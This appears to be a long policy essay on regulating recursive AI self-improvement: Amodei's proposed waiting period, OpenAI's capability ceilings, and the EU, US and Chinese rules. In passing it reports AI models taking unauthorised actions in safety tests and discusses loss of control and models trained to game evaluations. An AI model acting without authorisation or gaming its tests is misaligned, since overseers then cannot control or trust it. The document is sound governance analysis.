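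The same reasoning could support a real pause. If current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", as Amodei writes, safety researchers have plenty to study without anyone training a stronger one, so he needs another reason to keep going. He gives three in his second essay: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that careful developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. The benefits also matter to him personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

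### Five principles for a law

The second essay, published on 30 November, moved from a plan for companies to an outline for Congress. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives a detailed account of the five principles, which would bind only frontier developers:

1. Developers would assess a model's alignment and their own monitoring and security each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release. They would also report serious incidents.
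2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, much as large banks have government supervisors working inside them.
4. A waiting period would limit how quickly a new model could help to build the next one.
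5. Regulators would stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

The June proposal gave the government power over the deployment of a model. The November outline extends this power to training and internal use. This matters for self-improvement because a company can use a model to build its successor for months without releasing either. A regulator who controls only releases would act after the dangerous part had already happened.

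The fifth principle is potentially the most powerful, but Amodei leaves it the least developed. He prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power because he cares about what a model can do, not how much hardware went into it. He would let a qualified agency choose the thresholds and suggests no values himself. He also doesn't say how the agency would judge whether an improvement in safety "matches" an improvement in capability.

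The law would set a minimum, and states could go further. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits if it has failed to take reasonable care. This would give victims a remedy that a licence alone wouldn't, although they would still have to show that the company was at fault.

### The waiting period

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the fourth principle to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running away without stopping it. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, so people could study the model during the wait and use it to help them. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

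Anthropic has begun a trial of a milder version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the delay could grow over time.

It is easy to work out how much such a rule would slow things down. Suppose a developer needs *T* days to build each generation of models with the help of the last one, and must then wait *W* days before the new model can start on its successor. The number of generations in a year is

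365 / (*T* + *W*)

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 73.0 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Almost none | No limit | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

The building times are illustrations, not estimates of what any company can do. If a generation takes 120 days to build, a 60-day wait cuts the number of generations a year by a third. If it takes 20 days, the same wait cuts the number by three quarters, from about 18 a year to 4.6. A wait of *W* days limits developers to 365/*W* generations a year however fast they build, which is about 6 with a 60-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait. The rule therefore slows research least while it still moves at a human speed, and most when building becomes very fast, which is the situation people fear. Anthropic's 14-day trial is much weaker.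 It would slow a developer on a 120-day cycle by about a tenth, and its upper limit of 26 generations a year would reassure very few people.

Small differences in the number of generations matter because the gains multiply. If each generation were 1.5 times as good as the last on some measure, 18.3 generations in a year would bring a roughly 1,600-fold improvement, while 4.6 would bring a roughly 6-fold one. However, the rule limits the number of generations but does not limit the gain from each. A developer on the 120-day cycle who lost one generation in three could make up for it by raising the gain per generation from 1.5 to about 1.84 times, perhaps by spending more on each. The waiting period therefore differs from a control rod, which absorbs neutrons and so reduces how much each generation of the chain reaction produces.

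The table also assumes that the wait adds fully to the cycle. In practice a developer could use the time for work that doesn't need the new model, such as preparing data or installing hardware. If *a* days of the work need the new model and *b* days do not, the whole cycle takes

*a* + max(*b*, *W*)

A 60-day wait adds no delay to a 120-day cycle if half the work can go ahead without the new model. On a 20-day cycle split the same way, the developer would still get only 5.2 generations a year. Good scheduling can therefore cancel the rule's effect when the loop is slow, but it hardly helps when the loop is fast.

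The other assumption is that older models are no substitute for a new model during its wait. A developer could keep using an older model in the meantime, and if that model is nearly as good a researcher, the rule would delay research very little. The developer could also keep several models in development at once, each built with the newest model that had finished its wait, so that new models appeared more often than in the table. Even then, a model could not help build its successor until its own wait was over. A 60-day rule would still permit at most about six rounds of compounding a year, though it would not limit the number of models or progress from other sources.

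The rule's effect would also depend on how "much more capable" is interpreted. A developer might make many small improvements without any one being big enough to trigger the rule. And because safety work is exempt, somebody has to decide what counts as safety work. In Anthropic's trial, the company decides that itself, as Tech Trenches points out.

### OpenAI's alternative

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman set out the company's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, their two principles are that the limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew, and that a developer would have to show that its safeguards were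 sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. A speed limit alone would not prevent this, because a slower developer eventually reaches the same level. OpenAI proposes a ceiling, which people may raise later. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

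The company would base the thresholds on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* places in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own figures. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

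People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the proposal to an essay Pachocki published on 22 November. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious weakness in a rule about self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved only the program around its language model, so the model's perplexity would not have changed.

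Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a shared measure, and both companies want developers to prove they are safe enough before going further. They differ mainly on who decides. Altman and Brockman rely on standards the developers would agree among themselves. They don't give governments a specific role, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Amodei wants a law because he thinks a single company that ignored a voluntary rule could endanger everyone.

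### Slowing down before there is a law

Amodei himself estimates that Congress can take several years to act. His waiting period would itself need a law, so until one passes, the research will slow only if the companies choose to slow it. Both companies have done so at times, and those cases offer some evidence of whether voluntary restraint can last.

Axios reports that the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause its model training. In September the company again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, this time to work on safety and security, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman complain that they had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. They present shared standards partly as a way to keep more cautious companies from falling behind.

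Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost a large part of its several-month lead as a result. According to the second essay, Anthropic has also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

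Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase half of a three-month lead. Rivals did not wait for Anthropic, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It released new models on 9 November, ten days before the listing, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning that the delay made headlines. That rise proves little, as the post concedes, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Its stronger objection is that nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The delay is probably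 real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would want better proof.

Developers will sometimes voluntarily give up weeks or even months of work. But Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and a company that slows alone cannot be sure that anyone else will. This record supports Amodei's claim that the rules have to be binding. For now, slowing down while laws are written depends on the goodwill of the companies those laws are supposed to restrain.

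### Is it too weak?

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar replied to the November essay by repeating his call for a ban, writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, calls the essay a step in the right direction. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could accept only under an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

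Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to align very capable systems. Amodei thinks a year or two would make a great difference. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI, even if they use AI to speed up the work. Nobody has a good way to measure how far off a solution is, so both positions rest largely on judgement. If Lifland is right, the waiting period is far too weak. A 60-day rule could still allow twelve generations in two years, and each wait would end whether or not anyone had learned anything.

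Amodei can answer that the waiting period isn't meant to work alone. An agency could extend it, and under the fifth principle regulators could refuse to let a developer train the next model until safety caught up. If the agency were strict, this would amount to a pause, and the condition for ending it would be more closely tied to the actual danger than whether a department is fully staffed. But a lenient agency might never refuse anyone, so the proposal's strength depends on the agency enforcing it, and the outline leaves most of that agency's standards open.

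thezvi has a similar worry about the audits and risk reports. A company that wanted to game a required report could do so, and the post claims that Anthropic already prepares one safety document for California's law and another that it actually works from. The post also presses Amodei on what he would do if everyone could be made to stop. His objection about authoritarian states would disappear if they joined the pause. His other two, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible, would remain. Someone who rejects a pause only because of China is much closer to Lifland than someone who would reject it even if China agreed, and Amodei hasn't made clear which he is.

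### Does it suit the companies that propose it?

Other critics think the rules would be too strong or would help the wrong people. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could cope with rules like these, so the leading developers would write them, then shut everyone else out. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

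The law would apply only to frontier developers, so a start-up like Argil would have nothing to comply with at first. If it grew enough to challenge the leaders, it would have to pay for audits and evaluators out of a much smaller budget than theirs, and fixed costs of this kind do favour incumbents.

The effect of the waiting period is less clear. Anthropic's version starts only when a model advances the frontier. If a rule like that applied to everyone, it would slow the leader, and a company in second place could catch up during the wait. A rule that made every frontier developer wait after each much more capable model would slow them all and would tend to preserve their order. Whether the rule protected the leaders would therefore depend on what triggered the wait, which is a good reason not to let them draft that clause. But a rule isn't bad just because Anthropic might profit from it.

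Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on making AI trustworthy and none on the officials who could shut it down. That is unfair to Amodei's earlier work. In June he wanted to confine the power to block a model to four named risks, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But the November outline would let regulators stop training runs and internal use as well as releases, and an official with that power could favour a friendly company over a rival long before the public had heard of either company's model.

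## The case for letting the research proceed

Some people conclude that no official should have that power, at least for now. They would let research on self-improving AI proceed without its own law and rely on general law to deal with any harm. Currie, Leimeister and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, associate this view with Frank Easterbrook, an American judge who thought that the internet, like horses, didn't need its own law. They reject this view for AI because its workings are opaque and it can act without supervision.

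Few people in this camp want no rules at all. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Kevin Frazier (2026), who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues for "permissionless innovation" for most AI and regulation only for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". The disagreement is then over which risks count as proven. There are several arguments for waiting to regulate, and someone can accept one without the rest.

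### Rules that come too early

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge of Aston University described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. For example, a city could easily have restricted the first cars, but nobody foresaw smog or suburbs that people can't reach without driving. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops quickly, is hard to see into and spreads through many sectors at once.

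Frazier stresses how little is known. He quotes Amodei, who wrote in January that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology is advancing rapidly. Frazier's own example is proposals in Utah and Washington State that would make companies remind users of AI companions, in some cases every hour, that they are using an AI tool. Nobody knows whether these reminders work, and they might teach people to ignore more important warnings. Many such laws also lack a sunset clause, which would end the law on a set date unless legislators renewed it, so a mistake can stay in force for years.

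The best reply is that the loss of power could be much worse here than with cars. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* describes such an explosion as a point of no return, after which people could not regain lost control. Waiting may also teach legislators little. Nat Purser, who works on US policy at an institute that favours compulsory audits, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand. If she is right, legislators who wait could understand the models less and have less power over them.

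Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, so his dilemma is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules that would be hard to repeal. It is a much weaker reason to avoid simply requiring companies to report what they are doing, which would take little effort and give legislators some of the knowledge they lack. Waiting also has consequences. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* points out that early choices can harden into norms while governments wait, and that a lack of rules can unsettle investors.

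### What a delay would cost

Frazier also fears that badly written laws would block the innovation needed to solve society's most pressing problems. This is an argument from opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose something else. Nobody knows who would lose most from a delay, so their losses are easy to overlook. A delay is irreversible for a patient who dies during it, although those who want the law to come first say that a delay is recoverable.

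The cost could be very large. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a two-year delay would cost 12 million lives. In the earlier inequality, *D* would be 12 million and, if the danger is human extinction, *L* would be about 8 billion. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if the law lowered the probability of extinction by more than

12 million / 8 billion = 0.15 percentage points

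The figure would be even smaller if *L* included future generations, so opportunity cost alone doesn't defeat the case for passing the law first. But nobody can measure a law's effect on the risk of extinction to a tenth of a percentage point, so neither side can settle the matter by calculation.

The estimate of 12 million also errs in favor of the opponents of delay. Scientists could still use existing models during a halt to self-improvement research, so the loss is only what better models would have added. New medicines must also pass trials in patients. If hospitals can't test all the promising drugs they have now, extra ones will have to wait.

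### Learning from what researchers build

Amodei cited the need for evidence as his reason for not asking for binding rules before 2026. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, still thinks it is too soon for standards. He expects advanced AI to change which standards are possible and which ones people will want.

Some experiments on self-improvement support him. By running the systems, researchers found two faults that a regulator would want to know about: SEAL's gradual forgetting and the misleading internal score in A-Evolve-Training.

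However, this way of learning works only if people survive the mistakes. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, discusses developers who build models with traits such as anger or deceit to study them. He accepts that such models may teach us something, but he thinks the risk could eventually become too great. He thinks legislators should work out now how they would recognise when that happens.

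Lawmakers also have to find out what a company learns. METR's November review of Anthropic was one of the few outside assessments of how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The argument from learning is therefore much stronger for research that is published or must be disclosed than for secret work inside a company.

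### Freedom of inquiry

A state that licenses experiments decides which ideas people may test. The closest argument in the current debate is about speech. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI companies to ban, compel or alter content for partisan or ideological reasons. In a post quoted in Reason's *Trump just released a framework to govern AI* (2026), Ball agreed "heartily" and described this as protecting the free speech of developers and users.

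Protecting a model's output to people is different from protecting an experiment on how models improve themselves. To defend the experiment, a supporter of free inquiry must also argue that writing and changing a program is a way of exploring an idea, much like writing a paper. This is plausible for a university group with a small model. The Sanders–Casar bill's clause on systems that can "modify their own functions" might forbid such a group's work, even though the work endangers hardly anyone.

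Critics reply that the freedom to think and publish has never included the freedom to put other people in danger. Medical researchers need approval from an ethics board, and few people regard that as censorship. The argument from freedom is also weaker for a company that runs thousands of agents on unpublished work, because much of the justification for scientific freedom is that others can check the results.

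### Capture and abuse of power

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to make it serve the industry instead of the public. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar", is the best-known person to raise this objection. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article that strongly favours him. He accepts that losing control of superintelligence is a legitimate worry, but he sees no evidence for the level of alarm.

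In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that it would really be a government agency that approved models before release, and that approval could take years, as it does for aircraft and medicines.

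The evidence that a government might interfere with a regulator is stronger than the evidence that Anthropic has captured one. The Commerce Department has a centre for AI standards and safety that is supposed to be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A government would be much more tempted to interfere with an agency that could block a training run. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had a similar concern when he blocked a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, in September. He said it would give too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges".

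Warner's bill would have required developers to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). That would have been nothing like the wait Sacks fears. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, doubted that companies heading for the biggest stock-market listings in history would restrain themselves if it hurt their share price.

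This answers half of the problem well. A captured regulator that approves everything is little worse than no regulator, because the companies would otherwise approve their own work. But a captured regulator can also keep out new competitors, which the companies couldn't do as easily by themselves. A legislator who fears this could confine the regulator to a few named risks, as Amodei proposed in June, and could also make it publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court.

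### What the researchers say for it

The people who build self-improving systems mostly make a more practical case. In April 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro. The online magazine Foom described it beforehand as the first formal workshop explicitly on the subject. Its organisers, who included Schmidhuber, the proposer of the Gödel machine, expected more than 500 people. Tencent and Meta sponsored it.

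The website for ICLR's workshop *AI with Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement as "no longer a speculative vision" but a practical problem of building systems. The workshop's official abstract (ICLR, 2026) adds that self-improving systems are moving from laboratories into production. If so, someone needs to work out how to test them and how to undo a bad change. The organisers invited papers on both problems, and a regulator would need the same tools.

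Much of the work is also far from an intelligence explosion. The 110 papers in ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) include one on more efficient memory for agents and one on agents that improve academic presentations. A law that stopped all of this research would mostly stop work that people aren't worried about.

Other researchers have much larger ambitions. Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, a speaker and panellist at the workshop, is developing self-improving AI at a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports that the company raised more than $650 million within months. Clune hopes for systems that choose their own experiments as scientists do, and he puts the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. Schmidhuber says the only limits are the speed of light and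 the available computing power. Not everyone in the field is so confident, but odds like Clune's weaken the argument that it is too early to think about rules.

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Foom that the work is "unconscionable". He complained that his colleagues treat it like an obscure mathematical problem and ignore what it could do to society. The workshop had the usual sponsors, prizes and call for papers, which can make a dangerous aim look normal. Mingchen Zhuge, its main contact, agreed that the organisers could make the emphasis on safety clearer. But he said that the field was at an early stage, and that the organisers wanted to encourage a broad range of methods and would welcome safety research.

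Zhuge's answer fits poorly with the website's claim that self-improvement has already become a practical problem. Even if the field is young, now is the easiest time for researchers to make safety tests a normal part of their work. The website does list "alignment, security, and safety" among six themes for papers, but the official abstract lists five themes and omits this one. Still, an open workshop at least lets critics such as Krueger see what people are doing. If conferences refused the subject, companies could continue in private.

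### The administration and the House leadership

The Trump administration holds the most permissive version of this position. In *Washington's AI paralysis*, Basu (2026) sums up the president's attitude as "all gas, no brakes". In its March framework, the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI. Existing agencies would oversee AI in their own fields, and industry would take the lead in writing standards. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, but could not regulate AI development or punish developers for what other people do with their models.

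CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* (2026) notes that the administration's framework explicitly calls on Congress to act. But some of the legislation the administration wants would prevent other legislation. This matters for self-improvement because the research takes place during development and internal use. Without state rules on development or a new federal regulator, oversight would fall to agencies that mostly know about particular uses of AI, such as in medicine or transport. The administration does want national security agencies to be able to understand frontier models, but understanding a model doesn't give them the power to stop it.

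On 29 September Trump told Gold and Talcott that "there should be tremendous self-regulation" (*Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, 2026). When someone asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, praised the companies' plans for internal and external review and promised "steady hands at the wheel", but he did not promise legislation.

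The best argument for voluntary measures is that they can be quick. The companies signed an accord with Trump the same day Cruz's single objection stopped Warner's bill. By 3 December they had agreed to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). However, the public needs to read a commitment to judge it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

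Republicans in Congress are less united than this suggests. Josh Hawley of Missouri wants compulsory tests before models are deployed, and Cruz says he is working with senators from both parties on a bill about catastrophic risks. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, hopes the House will pass a lighter bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. That bill would give a new Commerce Department centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to develop and test rules for safe AI, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

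The House leadership will change in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the new House. They also cite a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a bill she and Obernolte introduced. Her new version would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

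### Ball's limited remedy

Ball also opposes new safety standards for now, but he is much less satisfied with the status quo. In his early 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he writes that the public relies mostly on "faith in the frontier labs". There were no compulsory safety standards for frontier models, no testing requirements for AI systems engineered by other AI systems, and no specific limits on what a company could do with the results of self-improvement. New laws in California and New York required developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risks, but did not assign anyone to check whether they did so.

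He still prefers this to standards that officials would write today, because he thinks those standards would probably make safety worse. His remedy is for private expert organisations to verify the companies' claims. They would mainly check whether a frontier developer keeps its public promises about safety and security, and would report their findings publicly and privately. They could also help industry write technical standards and report to the government on what automated AI research means for jobs, competition and national security. Federal agencies, not states, would oversee them.

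This might not require a new law, because an insurer could refuse to cover some of a developer's legal liability unless the developer passed verification. Congress could also write the arrangement into law, and Ball leaves that choice open. He expected the time for it to come within a year or two. He discloses a small stake in an AI insurance start-up that might benefit.

Ball's model is the financial audit. Investors trust a company's accounts because a private auditor, ultimately supervised by a federal regulator, has checked them. He estimates that auditors' fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue. But auditors check accounts against principles that all companies share, while Ball's verifiers would start with whatever each developer had promised. They could confirm, for instance, that Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model to build the next one. They would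 have no standard for deciding whether 14 days was enough, and they could not fail a developer that had promised nothing.

Ball acknowledges that verification might cost too much for new companies or become a formality. He also warns that the industry might capture the verifiers, and that both might then lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Using private verifiers therefore doesn't remove the problem that worries Sacks. The plan would still be better than unchecked promises, and it would give legislators reliable information while they decide whether to go further.

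### Laws that take effect by themselves

Skladany proposes to deal with the problem of timing by passing laws now that take effect only if certain things happen. His "adaptive" laws use three devices. A trigger brings a rule into force when a measurement reaches a set level. A sliding scale makes the rule stricter as the measurement rises. A decision tree prescribes different rules for different outcomes, so heavy job losses might lead to extra unemployment benefits, and job growth to better sick leave. Developers would know in advance which rules they would face under which conditions, and few would apply at first.

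Here is how such a law might work for self-improvement. The numbers are illustrations and come from no bill.

- **Measurement:** A public testing centre puts each new frontier model through 1,000 standard tasks and records *s*, the percentage of runs in which the model does something that nobody authorised.
- **Trigger:** The rule applies if *s* is above 2.
- **Consequence:** The developer must wait *W* days before using the model to build its successor, where *W* = 10 × (*s* − 2).

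A model that misbehaved in 2% of runs or fewer would face no wait. Freedom Bunker reports that in July the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2%. Those runs covered more than one model, but a single model with that score would have to wait 62 days. With only 122 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%, which would mean a wait of 25 to 124 days. With 1,000 runs and the same score, the range would narrow to about 47 to 81 days. A law of this kind therefore has to specify the size of the test as well as the threshold.

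The rule would let research continue at full speed as long as the models behaved well in tests, which should appeal to people who want evidence before regulation. But legislators would have to choose the 2% and the 10 days now, so they would still face the lack of knowledge Collingridge described. They could amend the numbers later, as Skladany points out. Developers might also train their models to do well on the test without making them safer.

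Adaptive laws suit gradual harms best. Statisticians can count lost jobs every month, for example, so a law can respond before most of the damage is done. A law that waited for a loss of control would be useless, so the trigger has to be a warning sign that reliably comes first. Skladany knows this and wants legislators to consider outright bans for catastrophic risks. He also thinks today's near-absence of AI regulation is dangerous, so he offers little support to anyone who would pass no law at all.

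### Regulating companies instead of models

The other design, which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, is a law on frontier AI that applies to large developers as companies, not to particular models or uses. The law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a set amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

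They criticise SB 1047, an unsuccessful California bill from 2024, for relying on the amount of computing power used to train a model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As computing power gets cheaper, more models that are no longer at the frontier would cross that threshold. A limit on training also misses the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, on which a system's abilities increasingly depend. Rules on how AI is used burden the hospitals and shops that adopt it, and may still miss dangers that arise while a developer is building a system.

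Entity-based regulation fits self-improvement well. A rule that covered only training would have missed all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains. A rule on the company would apply whichever part of a system the company altered, and whether or not it released the result. It could also cover things that aren't properties of a model, such as how the company protects its research secrets and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. A university experiment would normally fall outside the law.

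The design specifies who has duties but not what those duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately allow anything from light disclosure to strict controls, so people who disagree about nearly everything else could adopt the design.

The main weakness of a spending threshold is that a company's spending may not reflect how dangerous its research is. Frazier notes that the California and New York laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. A threshold based on spending is better, because a start-up can spend heavily before it earns anything, but it can still miss a company doing dangerous research. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, Recursive Superintelligence could spend the whole $650 million it has raised on self-improving AI without coming under the law. Legislators could add a separate trigger for companies that work mainly on self-improvement, but then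 they would have to define self-improvement after all.

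## What existing law already covers

Casar complains that advanced AI is less regulated than a food truck, which is true of permits. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get permission before it experiments with a self-improving system in its own laboratory. But AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers are still subject to existing law. Some recent laws impose duties specifically on AI developers, and the general law on carelessness, nuisance and fraud also applies to them.

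The AI laws treat a system differently depending on whether a company is still developing it, is using it in-house or has released it.

| Law | Applies from | Research and training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025 | Mostly exempt, unless a release follows | Unclear | Risk assessment, security, incident reports |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Exempt | Only for uses on the high-risk list | Assessment before sale and after a substantial modification |
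| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework | Regular risk summaries to the state | Public report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Exempt | Exempt | Security assessment and filing for influential services |

### Research and training

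Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", meaning that it may keep learning and change while people use it. Because of the word "may", the definition covers both an agent that rewrites its own instructions and a model whose weights never change. A self-adapting system therefore falls under the Act like any other, but its adaptiveness alone doesn't create extra duties.

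The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the full text of the Act, contains two exemptions that cover most experiments. One is for systems and models that exist solely for scientific research. The other is for research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in isolated environments to answer a research question, so its creators would have had no duties under the Act even if they had worked in Europe.

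The rules are more complicated for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research before releasing them. However, the provider's duty covers risks from a model's development, so a company that plans a release must also consider risks that arise before it.

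The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the details. Bengio, who has called for a ban on full RSI, chaired one of the groups that wrote it. CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act's binding rules. Providers may show that they comply in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

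Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They run quick evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. The code lists a model's ability to improve itself and to automate AI research as possible sources of risk. Every signatory must also assess four specified risks, including loss of control. The code's description of that risk mentions models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

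A recital in the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before its articles, lists models that train other models among the risks to consider, along with unintended problems of control. This answers most of a criticism in Stuff, where two computer scientists at the University of Galway write that the Act is strictly concerned with human misuse and does not explicitly mention recursive self-improvement. They are right that the Act does not use the phrase.

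The code still leaves companies a lot of discretion. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk and must complete a full assessment only before they put a model on the market. A signatory must review its safety framework if a material change in how it develops models could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. Handing most of its research to AI might count as such a change, but the company would be the first to judge whether it did.

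China comes closer to requiring permission for research. Under ethics rules that took effect in December 2023, universities, institutes and companies must submit some projects to an ethics committee. A few kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts, including the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. An experiment on a coding agent would probably not need the second review. China's separate measures on generative AI do not apply to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public.

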